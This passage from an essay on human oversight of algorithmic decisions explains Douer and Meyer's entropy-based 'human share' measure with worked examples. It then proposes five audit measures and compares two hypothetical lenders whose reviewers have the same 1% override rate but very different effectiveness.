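People follow machines more closely in some other settings. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in only some cases, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. A recommendation to release someone is more direct than a score of 7 out of 10, and may shield the judge from some blame if the decision turns out badly.

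Lee and colleagues call the effect they measured "algorithmic sensitivity". Low sensitivity means the people determine the result, rather than the particular score they see. It doesn't show whether they decide well, because officers who admitted applicants by lottery would have no sensitivity to the score either.

### Measuring the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, have tried to express a person's contribution as a single number. Their 2018 paper, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0.

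For a system that gives a yes-or-no output Y, followed by a person's final decision X, their formula is:

Human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] ÷ H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the final decisions, H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains once the machine's output is known, and H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the decisions and the output. If the output always predicts the decision, no entropy remains and the human share is 0. If the output doesn't help predict the decision at all, the share is 1.

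Suppose a system flags 20% of cases, and a person departs from its output at random in 1% of all cases. The person ends up flagging 20.6% of cases: 99% of those the system flagged and 1% of the others. The calculation is:

H(X | Y) = −0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.081 bits

H(X) = −0.206 × log₂ 0.206 − 0.794 × log₂ 0.794 ≈ 0.734 bits

Human share = 0.081 ÷ 0.734 ≈ 11%

A person who overrides one case in a hundred has an 11% share, because rare departures are hard to predict. More random overrides would raise the share further, but they would also do a lot of damage if the system is wrong in 1% of cases.

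| Random overrides | Human share | Wrong decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 |
| 1% of cases | 11% | 198 |
| 5% of cases | 37% | 590 |
| 10% of cases | 57% | 1,080 |
| 50% of cases | 100% | 5,000 |

A reviewer who corrected all 100 errors and nothing else would get the same 11% as one who overrides 100 cases at random, if the errors were spread evenly between flagged and unflagged cases. The formula uses only the outputs and the decisions, so it measures how much the reviewer changes outcomes but not whether the changes improve them.

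Even as a measure of influence, the share gives some odd results. A person who reversed every output would have a share of 0, because the machine's output would predict each decision perfectly. A doctor who diagnosed every patient before looking at the machine's answer, and always happened to agree with it, would also have a share of 0. Douer and Meyer define the share as the person's unique contribution, and the doctor adds nothing the machine had not already supplied. But the doctor might still have caught an error if there had been one.

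The model is more useful for predicting when a person will contribute little. In their main example, Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who knows how good the machine is and wants the same results as its designers. Once the machine's sensitivity (d′) is more than double the person's, the human share falls below 20%, even if the person has formal authority to make the final decision. If the person and the designers disagree about which errors matter most, the share can be much higher, because the person has more reason to depart from the machine's advice.

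People can also have a larger share in determining the results than a rational person would, by relying too little on a system that performs better than they do. This happened in laboratory experiments described in Douer and Meyer's *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), among participants who were poor at a classification task.

The original formula averages over many decisions and assumes that people and machines do not change. It also leaves out time, so an approval requirement and a veto can have the same score even if the person with the veto has only seconds to use it. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) develops separate measures for investigating single events.

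### Five measures together

An assessment of human control needs several measures. The first is opportunity, because a reviewer who sees a case too late to intervene cannot change its outcome. The others are the share of the machine's errors that reviewers catch, how much the machine influences the final decision, how much overrides improve outcomes, and whether a stop works when someone uses it.

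| Measure | Data an auditor needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity and intervention window | When the output appeared, when the reviewer opened the case, and when the decision took effect | Whether the reviewer used the time to think |
| Catch rate | Planted errors, or a random sample of cases that experts decide again | How reviewers would handle errors unlike the ones tested |
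| Influence of the machine | Final decisions on similar cases with randomly varied or hidden outputs | Whether the decisions are good |
| Value of overrides | Later outcomes, including some for cases that went the other way | How many errors nobody overrode |
| Whether a stop works | Timed drills that check what still happens afterwards | Whether anyone would decide to stop in time |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes conditions for effective review of AI-written software. It includes several similar checks, such as comparing the typical review time with the time available. It also compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and treats someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors as not reviewing at all. That goes too far, because a careful reviewer with weak evidence can do best by never overriding.

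### Two lenders with the same override rate

Two hypothetical lenders each use software that makes 10,000 loan decisions a month, of which 120 are wrong. Staff at each lender override 100 decisions, or 1%. At the first lender, no decision takes effect until an employee signs it. At the second, decisions go out after an hour unless an employee objects, and the only reviewer, who works part-time, opens just 3,000 files in time.

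| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per decision | 1% | 1% |
| Files opened before the decision takes effect | 100% | 30% |
| Average time per opened file | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Catch rate | 75% (90 of 120) | 5% (6 of 120) |
| Decisions that change if a right output becomes wrong | 25% | 94% |
| Mistaken overrides | 10 | 94 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 208 |
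| Decisions that still go out after a stop | None | 400 already in the queue |

The influence figures come from comparing reviewers' decisions when the software is right with their decisions when it is wrong. At the first lender, the final decision is right 99.9% of the time when the software is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. If the files are otherwise similar, changing the output from right to wrong changes about 25% of decisions. At the second lender, it changes 94%, so the software effectively determines the decision. For borderline applications with no clear right answer, the lenders could vary the recommendation at random and measure how often reviewers follow it.

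Suppose the software refuses 20% of applicants and the overrides are spread evenly between refusals and approvals. Douer and Meyer's formula then gives both lenders a human share of 11%, even though the first lender's staff prevent two thirds of the bad decisions and the second lender would make fewer bad decisions with no reviewer.

The second lender might respond by hiring more reviewers. If they opened every file but worked at the same speed and with the same skill, they would catch 20 errors instead of 6, but also make about 313 mistaken overrides. Total wrong decisions would rise from 208 to about 413. The reviewers need better information or more time per file before they review more files.

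Its stop button has a separate fault. It halts the scoring software, but another program keeps sending out decisions already in the queue. A drill that checked only whether the scoring had stopped would miss this. The first lender's stop button works, but the drill doesn't test whether an employee would dare to press it on a busy day.

### Getting the data

An auditor could not fill in that table from an ordinary list of overrides. For each case, the lender would need to keep the software's version and output, the evidence on the reviewer's screen, the final decision, and the relevant times. Recording the reviewer's own view before they see the output would help distinguish agreement from deference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers make such a first judgment and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring reasons either way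 would remove the extra burden that discouraged Poland's job counsellors from changing a profile, though tired reviewers might paste the same reason into every file.

The lender should also assign cases to reviewers at random and record how it did so. This takes little effort, and it lets an auditor compare reviewers without worrying that one of them was given all the difficult applicants. The bail study shows how much an auditor can learn this way. It also shows that a company with a few reviewers and a few hundred cases each will probably learn more about the team than about any individual.

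It is harder to learn how cases would have turned out under the opposite decision. A lender can already track its low-side overrides, the loans its officers approved despite a failing score. To learn about its high-side overrides, where officers refuse applicants with passing scores, it could approve a small random sample of those applicants, with limits on the amounts. In bail or medicine, a random exception could put someone in danger, so researchers may have to rely on existing differences between judges or doctors.

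The auditor also has to check agreements, because they contain the missed errors. Checking all 100 of a lender's overrides would be easy, but it would not reveal the 30 errors that staff missed at the first lender or the 114 at the second. A random sample of 300 agreements would contain about one error at the first lender and three or four at the second, too few to tell the lenders apart reliably. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 6 and 23. Planting 100 errors at each lender would show the difference with much less work, as long as the reviewers did not recognise them as planted.
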